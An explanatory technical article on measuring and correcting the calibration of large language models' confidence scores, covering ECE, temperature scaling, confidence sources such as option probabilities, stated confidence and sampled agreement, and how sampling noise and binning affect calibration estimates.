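# Post-hoc calibration of large language models and why gains differ across models

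## What calibration is and what a post-hoc correction does

When a large language model answers a question, it is often possible to also obtain its *confidence*, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the answer is correct. A model is *calibrated* when its confidences match the observed share of correct answers, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A model is *overconfident* if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and *underconfident* if its average confidence is lower.

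Judging calibration takes many answers. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to weather forecasting. They quote the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% forecast of rain was not wrong just because one garden stayed dry, but that it should rain on about 80% of such days over a long run.

*Post-hoc calibration* corrects a model's confidences after training without changing the model. An analyst takes a set of questions with known answers (the *calibration set*), compares the model's confidence in its answers with their accuracy, and fits a small function that turns each raw confidence into a corrected one. This function, the *correction map*, can have as few as one parameter.

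### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and its confidence takes only three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of answers × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.010 |

Accuracy over all 100 answers is 0.68 and average confidence is 0.775, so the model is overconfident by 0.095. A user who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence will accept the top group, and a fifth of those answers are wrong.

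The most common summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

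where Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m. In the example this is 0.075 + 0.030 + 0.010 = 0.115. The result is larger than the overall overconfidence of 0.095 because the formula takes absolute values, and the underconfident group at the bottom cannot cancel the overconfident ones. (On a finite test set ECE also picks up sampling noise, and it depends on the choice of bins.)

A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points at 0.95 and 0.70 fall below it, which indicates overconfidence, and the point at 0.45 is slightly above it. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only three answers out of a thousand.

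A post-hoc correction can convert each confidence p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), divide by 2.1, and convert the result back to a probability. The three confidences become 0.80, 0.60 and 0.48, and ECE drops from 0.115 to 0.006. A single divisor removes nearly all the error because the confidences were too extreme at both ends, a pattern that division can undo. But 2.1 suits these particular 100 answers, so 0.006 overstates how well the method works. A fair estimate needs a test set that wasn't used to choose the divisor.

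### Calibration and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have useless confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but every answer gets the same score, so the scores can't be used to choose which answers to check.

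That model lacks *discrimination*, the ability of the confidence to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. A model with a confidence of 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated, because none of its answers at 0.98 are correct.

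A good ranking is often not enough in practice. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, explain why with the example of a charity that pays $0.68 for each letter it sends to past donors. The charity should write to a person when the probability of a donation, times the likely amount, exceeds $0.68. To apply this rule, it has to estimate each person's probability of donating. Knowing only who is more likely to donate isn't enough, because a less likely donor may give more.

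Two further scores respond to calibration and discrimination together. Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score. Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that no other number scores better on average than the true probability. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a single wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 makes it infinite. Both scores can also cover all the answer options at once. Log loss is then the average of −log of the probability assigned to the correct option. The Brier score sums squared errors over the options and ranges from 0 to 2, but many authors now report half of that, so published Brier scores are not always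 comparable.

The table below shows the four measures for the example, its corrected version, and two extreme models that also get 68 of the 100 answers right.

| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.70 / 0.45 (raw) | 0.115 | 0.65 | 0.217 | 0.668 |
| 0.80 / 0.60 / 0.48 (corrected) | 0.006 | 0.65 | 0.202 | 0.591 |
| 0.68 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.218 | 0.627 |
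| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.307 | 1.259 |

The raw model's confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but its Brier score is barely better than that of always predicting 0.68, and its log loss is worse. Miscalibration cancels out the benefit of ranking the answers this way. The correction restores that benefit without improving the ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.65.

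Silva Filho and colleagues describe the general rule behind this. The expected value of a proper score is the sum of a *calibration loss*, from the mismatch between confidences and frequencies, and a *refinement loss*, from giving the same confidence to answers that turn out differently. The raw model's Brier score of 0.217 consists of a calibration loss of 0.015 and a refinement loss of 0.202. A correction map that keeps distinct confidences distinct can remove the calibration loss but cannot change the refinement loss. For the model in the last row, all of the loss is calibration loss, so a map that sent 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0 would make its confidence perfect.

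### From logits to a confidence

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For a multiple-choice question, the analyst puts the question and its options in the prompt and reads the probability that the next token is A, B, C or D. Other tokens usually get some probability too, so analysts commonly rescale the four probabilities to sum to one. The most probable option counts as the model's answer, and its probability, called an *option probability*, counts as the confidence. If the four logits are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the rescaled probabilities are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, so the model answers A with a confidence of 0.81.

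*Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by one positive number T, the *temperature*, before the softmax. With T = 2, the same four options get 0.55, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12. With T = 0.5, the confidence in A rises to 0.98. Option A stays the most probable whatever the value of T, so the correction never changes the model's accuracy. The earlier example, which divided by 2.1, applied temperature scaling to two outcomes, "right" and "wrong". The two versions differ when confidence is below 0.5. With two outcomes, a divisor above 1 raises the confidence towards 0.5, which is why 0.45 went up, but with four options the same divisor lowers the leading probability towards 0.25.

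Calibration as defined here concerns only the probability of the model's top option. Silva Filho and colleagues call this *confidence calibration* and warn that it is much weaker than requiring the whole list of option probabilities to match the observed frequencies. A model's probabilities can match how often its first choice is correct without matching how often its second choice is.

Whether the raw option probabilities need correcting depends a good deal on how the model was trained. A *base model* is trained only to predict text, by minimising log loss on the next token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this should make the model well calibrated. Suppose a model were only 60% accurate on the questions where it puts 70% on its leading answer. It could lower its loss by moving some probability off that answer in those cases,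 and training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. They assume that training finds these improvements, and their theory only partly supports that assumption, but their experiments fit it well. On open-ended questions, with confidence taken from 50 sampled answers per question, nearly all the base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

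A *post-trained model* is a base model that has been trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards. Most of the assistants people use are post-trained. Much of this further training does not minimise log loss, so the argument that minimising log loss leads to calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models are overconfident.

### Two temperatures, and other meanings of calibration

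The calibration temperature uses the same formula as the "temperature" setting in chatbots and programming interfaces but serves a different purpose, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out. A user sets the *sampling temperature* by hand to control how varied the generated text is, and changing it can change the answer. An analyst fits the calibration temperature to labelled examples, and it changes only the confidence attached to an answer. Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model's output more repeatable but doesn't make the underlying option probabilities more accurate.

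"Calibration" can also mean correcting a language model's tendency to favour certain answer labels whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this tendency in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, two examples of film reviews labelled with their sentiment, then the string "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" equal probability, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for a content-free input such as "N/A". For example, a review that scores 0.60 for Positive and 0.40 for Negative would score 0.97 and 1.05 after division, which changes the prediction to Negative.

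Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration can flip the model's answer, and its aim is to make answers more accurate. It needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, whereas temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy. Zhao and colleagues distinguish their goal from matching confidence to accuracy, but both are still called calibration, and *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tests "label-bias calibrations" of this kind. The word has at least one more meaning. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) ask whether the uncertainty in a model's own generated text equals its log loss on human text, which concerns long passages rather than right and wrong answers.

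### A short history

Forecasters checked their probabilities against outcomes long before anyone trained a classifier on a computer. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. The single-number correction is also older than its name. Mattei and Loureiro find it in a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test calibration. A fitted value of 1 meant that the probabilities needed no change.

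Machine learning researchers took up the problem because some of their best classifiers produced scores that were not probabilities. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, and its output is a distance from that boundary. Platt (1999) trained the machine first, then fitted a two-parameter S-shaped curve to turn these distances into probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) worked on naive Bayes, which treats each attribute of an example as independent evidence. Real attributes tend to overlap, so the classifier counts the same evidence several times and its scores crowd towards 0 and 1, although it often ranks examples well. They sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten bins of equal size, and replaced each score with the observed class frequency in its bin. *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (Zadrozny and Elkan,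 2002) presented a method for any classifier that ranks examples, and a way to combine two-class estimates when there are more than two classes.

A 2005 comparison found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this no longer held for newer, larger networks, and that scaling with a single temperature usually removed most of the calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of an old five-layer network from 4.9% to 2.0%. On the Reuters news articles, where ECE started below 1%, temperature scaling made it very slightly worse. In these three cases, the reduction was larger when the initial error was larger.

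Calibration studies of the current type of language model began around 2020 and first used the probabilities of the generated text, much as one would with a classifier. OpenAI documented the effect of post-training on calibration in its GPT-4 technical report, but few developers have published similar results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they note that they may have missed isolated cases. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's confidence will therefore usually have to measure its calibration first.

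### The order of work

1. Choose a confidence score. Option probabilities are one choice, and a confidence that the model writes out in words is another.
2. Measure the calibration error on labelled questions, and work out how much of it is only sampling noise.
3. Fit a temperature on the calibration set.
4. If one number leaves a clear pattern of error, try a more flexible correction map.
5. Check that there are enough labelled examples to support the map. A flexible one needs more of them than a temperature does.
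6. Measure the error that remains on a separate test set, and again on new data if the questions or the model have changed.

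## Choosing which confidence score to calibrate

A confidence is the probability of some event, so the analyst has to define that event before choosing how to estimate its probability. On a multiple-choice test, the event is usually that the model's option matches the answer key. With free text, it is that the answer means the same as a reference answer, whatever the wording, so a person or another model has to judge the match. Extraction is harder to define because correctness can be measured by field or by record. If a model fills in five fields from a trial report, and each field independently has a 90% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.9 is calibrated for the expected share of correct fields but is far too high for the whole record, which has a 0.9⁵, or 0.59, chance of being right.

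In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate the event being predicted from the confidence score. A *verifier* grades each answer between 0 and 1, and a *confidence function* produces the score to compare with that grade. When the verifier gives only 0 or 1, its average within a bin is the accuracy. When it gives partial credit, ECE can still be computed using average credit in place of accuracy, but AUROC can't, because it needs each answer to be either right or wrong. Hao and colleagues also advise restricting the confidence function to the part of the output that the verifier checks, which rescaled option probabilities already do.

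### Option letters

The probability of an option letter takes the least compute to obtain, since the model only has to process the question once. Its most common problem in post-trained models is saturation, where nearly all the confidences are close to 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on four multiple-choice datasets. Many of the instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter for every question, though Mistral's did not.

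A saturated confidence score can still contain useful information. Confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99 look the same on a reliability diagram, but dividing their log-odds by 5 gives 0.86 and 0.71. If answers at 0.9999 really are right more often, temperature scaling can use the difference. Müller and colleagues warn that no correction can recover information that the scores have lost. It is therefore worth storing unrounded log-probabilities and checking AUROC before giving up on a saturated score.

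A worse failure occurs when the model can't use the letters to tell inputs apart. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, asked BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on biomedical articles, to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five classes coded A to E. In five of the nine set-ups they could interpret, the model chose the same letter for all 2,000 sentences. Temperature scaling could not have fixed this, because it doesn't change which letter scores highest. They did not establish whether the prompts, a preference for certain letters or something else caused the failure.

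### Summing or averaging over a label's text

Rasmussen and Qin then scored the text of each label instead of a letter. The model assigns a probability to every token of the label, given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens. For a label of L tokens,

summed score = Σₜ log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens of the label)

averaged score = summed score / L

and a softmax over the labels' scores gives the confidences. With the tokenizer they used, RESULTS has three tokens and CONCLUSIONS has five. The table below takes these two labels alone, with invented scores for two sentences.

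| Sentence | Scoring | RESULTS (3 tokens) | CONCLUSIONS (5 tokens) | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summed | −0.6 | −3.0 | RESULTS, 0.92 |
| 1 | Averaged | −0.2 | −0.6 | RESULTS, 0.60 |
| 2 | Summed | −1.5 | −2.0 | RESULTS, 0.62 |
| 2 | Averaged | −0.5 | −0.4 | CONCLUSIONS, 0.52 |

Averaging takes a third off the confidence for sentence 1 and changes the answer for sentence 2.

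If all the labels had the same length L, averaging would divide every score by L, which is temperature scaling with T = L. With two three-token labels, summed scores of −0.6 and −3.0 would give the first label a confidence of 0.92, and averaging would give it 0.69, the same as a temperature of 3. Fitting a temperature afterwards would produce identical confidences from either scoring rule. If the best temperature for the sums were 6, for example, the best one for the averages would be 2. A published temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the scores were summed or averaged.

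When labels differ in length, no single temperature converts summed confidence into averaged confidence. A temperature of 6 does so for sentence 1, but no temperature can for sentence 2, because summing and averaging rank its labels differently.

The summed score is easier to justify as a probability because it gives the model's own distribution over the candidate labels. Rasmussen and Qin describe averaging as a widely used heuristic with no such interpretation. But an extra token can only lower a sum. With summed scores, all three of their language models did worst on CONCLUSIONS, the class with the longest name, which is consistent with a length penalty but doesn't prove one. Averaging can instead favor long labels. After the first part of a long word, the remaining tokens are often almost certain, so they barely change the sum but still increase the divisor. In their tests, the choice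 between summing and averaging reversed which of two models looked better calibrated before any correction. Labels with equal numbers of tokens avoid the problem, where the task allows them.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of small changes to French inputs, averages the scores and then searches for a temperature between 0.05 and 200. The range has to include values below 1 because averaging may already have flattened the confidences too much.

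Neither score carries over easily to free text. An answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, so the probability of any one wording is too low. Length also matters much more. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of 0.13, and at 1,000 tokens it is about 0.00004. Müller and colleagues had this problem with a method that groups alternative tokens by meaning and then multiplies the confidences of all the tokens. On long answers, its scores fell towards zero whether the answers were right or wrong. Averaging prevents this, but the average is no longer the probability of any particular event. Hao and colleagues average the logits of the generated tokens and use a fitted curve to convert the average into a probability.

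### Asking the model about its own answer

A *stated confidence* is one that the model writes out. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompts the model for an integer from 0 to 100 in a separate call after the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead gives the model ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Both approaches need only text output.

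The confidence scores that models state cluster on a few round values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions and asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 with each answer. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were correct. The stated scores still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88.

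Temperature scaling cannot adjust a confidence of exactly 100%, because its log-odds are infinite and stay infinite when divided by any temperature. The analyst has to either cap such values first, at 99% for example, or replace each stated value with the accuracy observed for it on the calibration set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the replacement would turn 100% into about 79%, which is accurate on average, but two thirds of its answers would then have the same confidence.

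Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model they tested. They measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a score that equals 1 when the confidence reflects all the information behind the answer. Switching to the 0 to 20 scale raised this score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

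A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidences from three prompt formats. The correlations between formats were all well below 0.6, the threshold set in advance for a stable measure, and one was slightly negative. This may be partly because one format produced so little variation, with 13,121 of its 15,000 responses at 90 or higher. Still, a correction fitted with one prompt can't be trusted with another.

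Stated confidence can also be much further from accuracy than token probabilities are. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, which got 16% of the answers right, had an ECE of 0.50 with token probabilities and 0.78 with stated confidence. Some models also failed to state their confidence in a form that a program could read. Leaving those answers out changes the set of questions being tested, so a fair comparison has to report how many were left out.

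*P(True)* uses a similar question but takes the confidence from token probabilities. The model sees its own answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the probability of (A) is the confidence. This gives a continuous score for whether a free-text answer is correct, without the difficulties of multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. However, Müller and colleagues found that many models gave values near 1 with no meaningful relation to correctness. P(True) is an option probability with two options, so it saturates as other option probabilities do.

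### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of responses that give the most common answer as the confidence score. The number of samples limits the score's precision. Ten samples allow only steps of 0.1, and if the model gives an answer 70% of the time, the observed share has a standard error of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty.

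With free text, someone first has to decide which responses count as the same answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, developed a procedure for this called *Sem-ECE*:

1. Draw 50 responses to each question.
2. Have a judge model, GPT-5.4 in their experiments, group the responses by meaning.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the responses as the confidence.
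4. Grade the answer against the reference, and compute ECE over all questions with ten bins.

Step 3 is biased upward. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true share of each is 0.50, but the larger observed share averages 0.62 over ten samples and 0.56 over fifty. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a held-out version too, which picks the answer on one half of the samples and measures its share on the other half, averaged over ten random splits. This gives 0.50 on average in the evenly divided case, but it can underestimate the most likely answer's share. If the true shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and each half has 25 samples, the less likely answer is picked about 15% of the time, and the held-out confidence averages 0.57. Wang and colleagues prove that both versions approach the true share of the most likely answer as the number of samples grows.

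The procedure was tested on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 without reasoning, and Mistral Large. The table gives ECE for the five models together.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement, same samples | Agreement, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.458 | 0.323 | 0.311 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.690 | 0.556 | 0.542 |
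| PopQA (little-known people and things) | 0.382 | 0.340 | 0.334 |

The held-out version had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. The comparison somewhat disadvantages stated confidence, because Wang and colleagues counted every unreadable stated confidence as 100%. Holding out samples lowers ECE by only about 0.01, and part of that reduction comes from the models' overconfidence, since anything that lowers an overconfident model's scores will reduce its ECE. According to Wang and colleagues' theory, on some moderately close questions the held-out version has the lower ECE but is further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

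The remaining errors are large because agreement measures consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer 84% of the time on average but was right on only 48% of the questions. The ECE was 0.20 for its stated confidence and 0.35 for held-out agreement. Sem-ECE only measures this error, but held-out agreement is a natural input for a correction map.

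Müller and colleagues judged agreement much more favourably. With ten samples per prompt on seven science and mathematics datasets, it was the only one of their four methods for long answers that they considered well calibrated. Their tasks had fixed options or numerical answers, which makes grouping answers easier, while the models tested by Wang and colleagues got between 5% and 61% of the questions right. One of the summary measures Müller and colleagues used, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also lenient because it can be perfect even when confidence is 0.3 too high everywhere.

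### Before or after the reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, the *trace*, before its final answer. An analyst with access to token probabilities can read the probability of the model's answer letter after the trace, or make the model answer immediately without a trace and read it then. The immediate answer may differ from the final one and be right less often, so its probability needs separate accuracy figures and a separate correction.

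The late reading depends on a single trace. If the trace ends by concluding that the answer is B, the probability of B will be close to 1, however doubtful the steps were. Suppose seven out of ten traces end in B and three in C. Each late reading gives its own trace's answer a probability of 0.99, even though the model reaches B only 70% of the time. Sampling several traces and measuring how often their answers agree captures this uncertainty.

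Not every model saturates in this way. Müller and colleagues read the label's probability after the trace and found near-certain values in gpt-oss and Magistral, whose traces settled on one option early. The traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and these models' final probabilities stayed spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of the base models or better. The models also differ in many other ways, and Müller and colleagues offer differences in training only as a plausible explanation.

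### Access and cost

| Score | What it requires | Work per question | Free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Token probabilities at one position | One short call | No |
| Label text | Token probabilities for text the analyst supplies | One pass per label | Only with a list of candidate answers |
| Stated confidence | Text output | A few extra tokens, or a second short call | Yes |
| P(True) | Token probabilities at one position | The answer plus one short call | Yes |
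| Agreement | Text output and a way to group answers | Typically 10 to 50 full answers, plus grouping | Yes |

Measuring agreement between responses can take a great deal of computation. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each of the four options in a multiple-choice question separately, ten times each, for 40 responses per question. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, responses averaged about 2,400 tokens, so each question took about 96,000.

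The choice often depends on which scores the provider makes available. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, log-probabilities are available only when the reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. The same restriction applies to the sampling temperature, so anyone measuring agreement between samples from these models can't control how varied the samples are. Anthropic's interface for requests in OpenAI's format always leaves log-probabilities empty, according to its documentation from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also returns one response per request, so fifty samples take fifty requests.

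Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported on Google's forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

Open-weight models give analysts more confidence scores to choose from. DeepInfra, a company that hosts these models, returns the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives, which is usually enough to score option letters and P(True). Scoring a label's full text requires probabilities for words the model did not generate, so an analyst may have to run the model directly.

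## Measuring calibration error and separating it from sampling noise

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero. If it gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.7, it should get 14 of them right on average, but it could easily get 12 or 16, and either result leaves a gap of 0.1 in that bin. ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The *noise floor* is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a given test set, so an ECE close to it is not evidence of miscalibration.

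### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, and assume for simplicity that its accuracy is 0.7 in every bin. With 20 answers in a bin, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102. The deviations are roughly normal, so the average gap in each bin is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, which is 0.082. ECE is a weighted average of the ten gaps, so it also averages 0.082 from sampling noise alone. With 2,000 answers there are 200 in each bin, the standard deviation falls to 0.032, and the noise floor falls to 0.026.

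Boelts, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*, derive the general formula for N answers, with n_b answers at a confidence of about p_b in bin b:

noise floor ≈ √(2/π) · (1/N) · Σ_b √(n_b · p_b · (1 − p_b))

When the bins are equally full, the floor grows in proportion to √(B/N), where B is the number of bins and N is the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The formula is less reliable when a bin is expected to contain fewer than about five right answers or fewer than about five wrong ones.

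A simulation avoids the approximation and works for any test set:

1. Keep the model's confidences and set aside the record of which answers were right.
2. Mark each answer "right" at random, with a probability equal to its confidence.
3. Compute ECE with the same bins as for the real results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The average is the noise floor, and a calibrated model would exceed the 95th percentile only one time in twenty.

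Estimating the noise floor takes seconds and needs no further calls to the model. The analyst has to repeat it after a correction, because the correction changes the confidences. If temperature scaling lowers confidences from around 0.95 to around 0.80, the noise floor for 200 answers in ten bins of 20 rises from 0.039 to 0.071, because outcomes vary more at 0.80 than at 0.95.

### Noise hides small errors more than large ones

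Subtracting the noise floor from a measured ECE would overcorrect. When a bin's true gap is zero, any chance deviation counts as error, but when the true gap is 0.20, chance makes the observed gap larger about as often as smaller, and the two effects nearly cancel. The table continues the example above, with confidence too high by the same amount in all ten bins.

| True gap | Average ECE, 200 answers | Average ECE, 2,000 answers |
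|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.052 |
| 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.200 |

With 200 answers, a model that is overconfident by five points is hard to distinguish from a perfectly calibrated one. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a real calibration error. With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable, and detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000. These numbers are only a rough guide for ECE because the simulations used the root-mean-square gap, which weights large gaps more heavily.

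*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects a language model's ECE, using subsets of WinoBias, a test of gender bias. Average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, a small change because the true error was large. The standard deviation between subsets fell much more, from 0.038 to 0.008. Some of that fall is artificial, because the subsets were drawn from only 771 items and those of 500 overlap heavily.

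### How the bins change the result

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the answers in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero, although every confidence is wrong by 0.08. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning can lower the true calibration error but never raise it. In its experiment with a recalibrated image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that.

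Using more bins increases the noise in ECE. In one of Boelts and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 cases, going from 5 bins to 50 raised ECE from 0.025 to 0.059, but the noise floor rose from 0.019 to 0.056, so nearly all of the increase was noise. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to a binned ECE to allow for hidden error. With ten equal-width bins, that adds 0.1, which is larger than many of the errors being measured, so it is more useful as a safety margin than as an estimate.

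*Equal-width* bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, and *equal-mass* bins each hold the same number of answers. If a model's confidences are saturated, nearly all of them fall into the top equal-width bin, and ECE becomes little more than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Equal-mass bins separate answers at 0.99 from answers at 0.9999, which is useful if their accuracy differs. They work less well for stated confidences, because if two thirds of a model's answers are marked "100%", there is no sensible way to divide those answers between bins.

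Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins consistently less biased on simulated results from image classifiers. Boelts and colleagues found that equal-mass bins raised the noise floor, and chose equal-width bins. The disagreement may arise because the two groups measured different kinds of gap on confidences with different distributions. Analysts should choose the bin type before seeing the results and use the same bins for every model and for the noise floor.

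### Debiased and smooth estimators

A *debiased estimator* subtracts the expected contribution of noise in each bin. This is easiest with squared gaps, because noise adds the variance of the bin's accuracy to the squared gap on average. The version that Kumar and colleagues analyse is

squared calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · [gap_b² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)]

Suppose a bin has a confidence of 0.80 and 14 of its 20 answers are right. The squared gap is 0.010, and subtracting the correction of 0.21/19 = 0.011 gives a result slightly below zero, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. With 140 right out of 200, the correction shrinks to 0.001 and most of the squared gap remains. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate grows with √B for the corrected estimator and with B for the uncorrected one, where B is the number of bins.

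Absolute gaps have no such simple correction. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes an approximate one. It treats each bin's true accuracy as normally distributed around the observed value, calculates how much this variation would inflate ECE, and subtracts that amount.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their *monotonic sweep* starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, assuming that any dip is noise. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its calibration measurements. The sweep was less biased than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models but more biased for perfectly calibrated ones, so the debiased estimator seems the better choice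 after a successful correction. The sweep's assumption also needs checking for language models, because a dip in accuracy at high confidence may be real.

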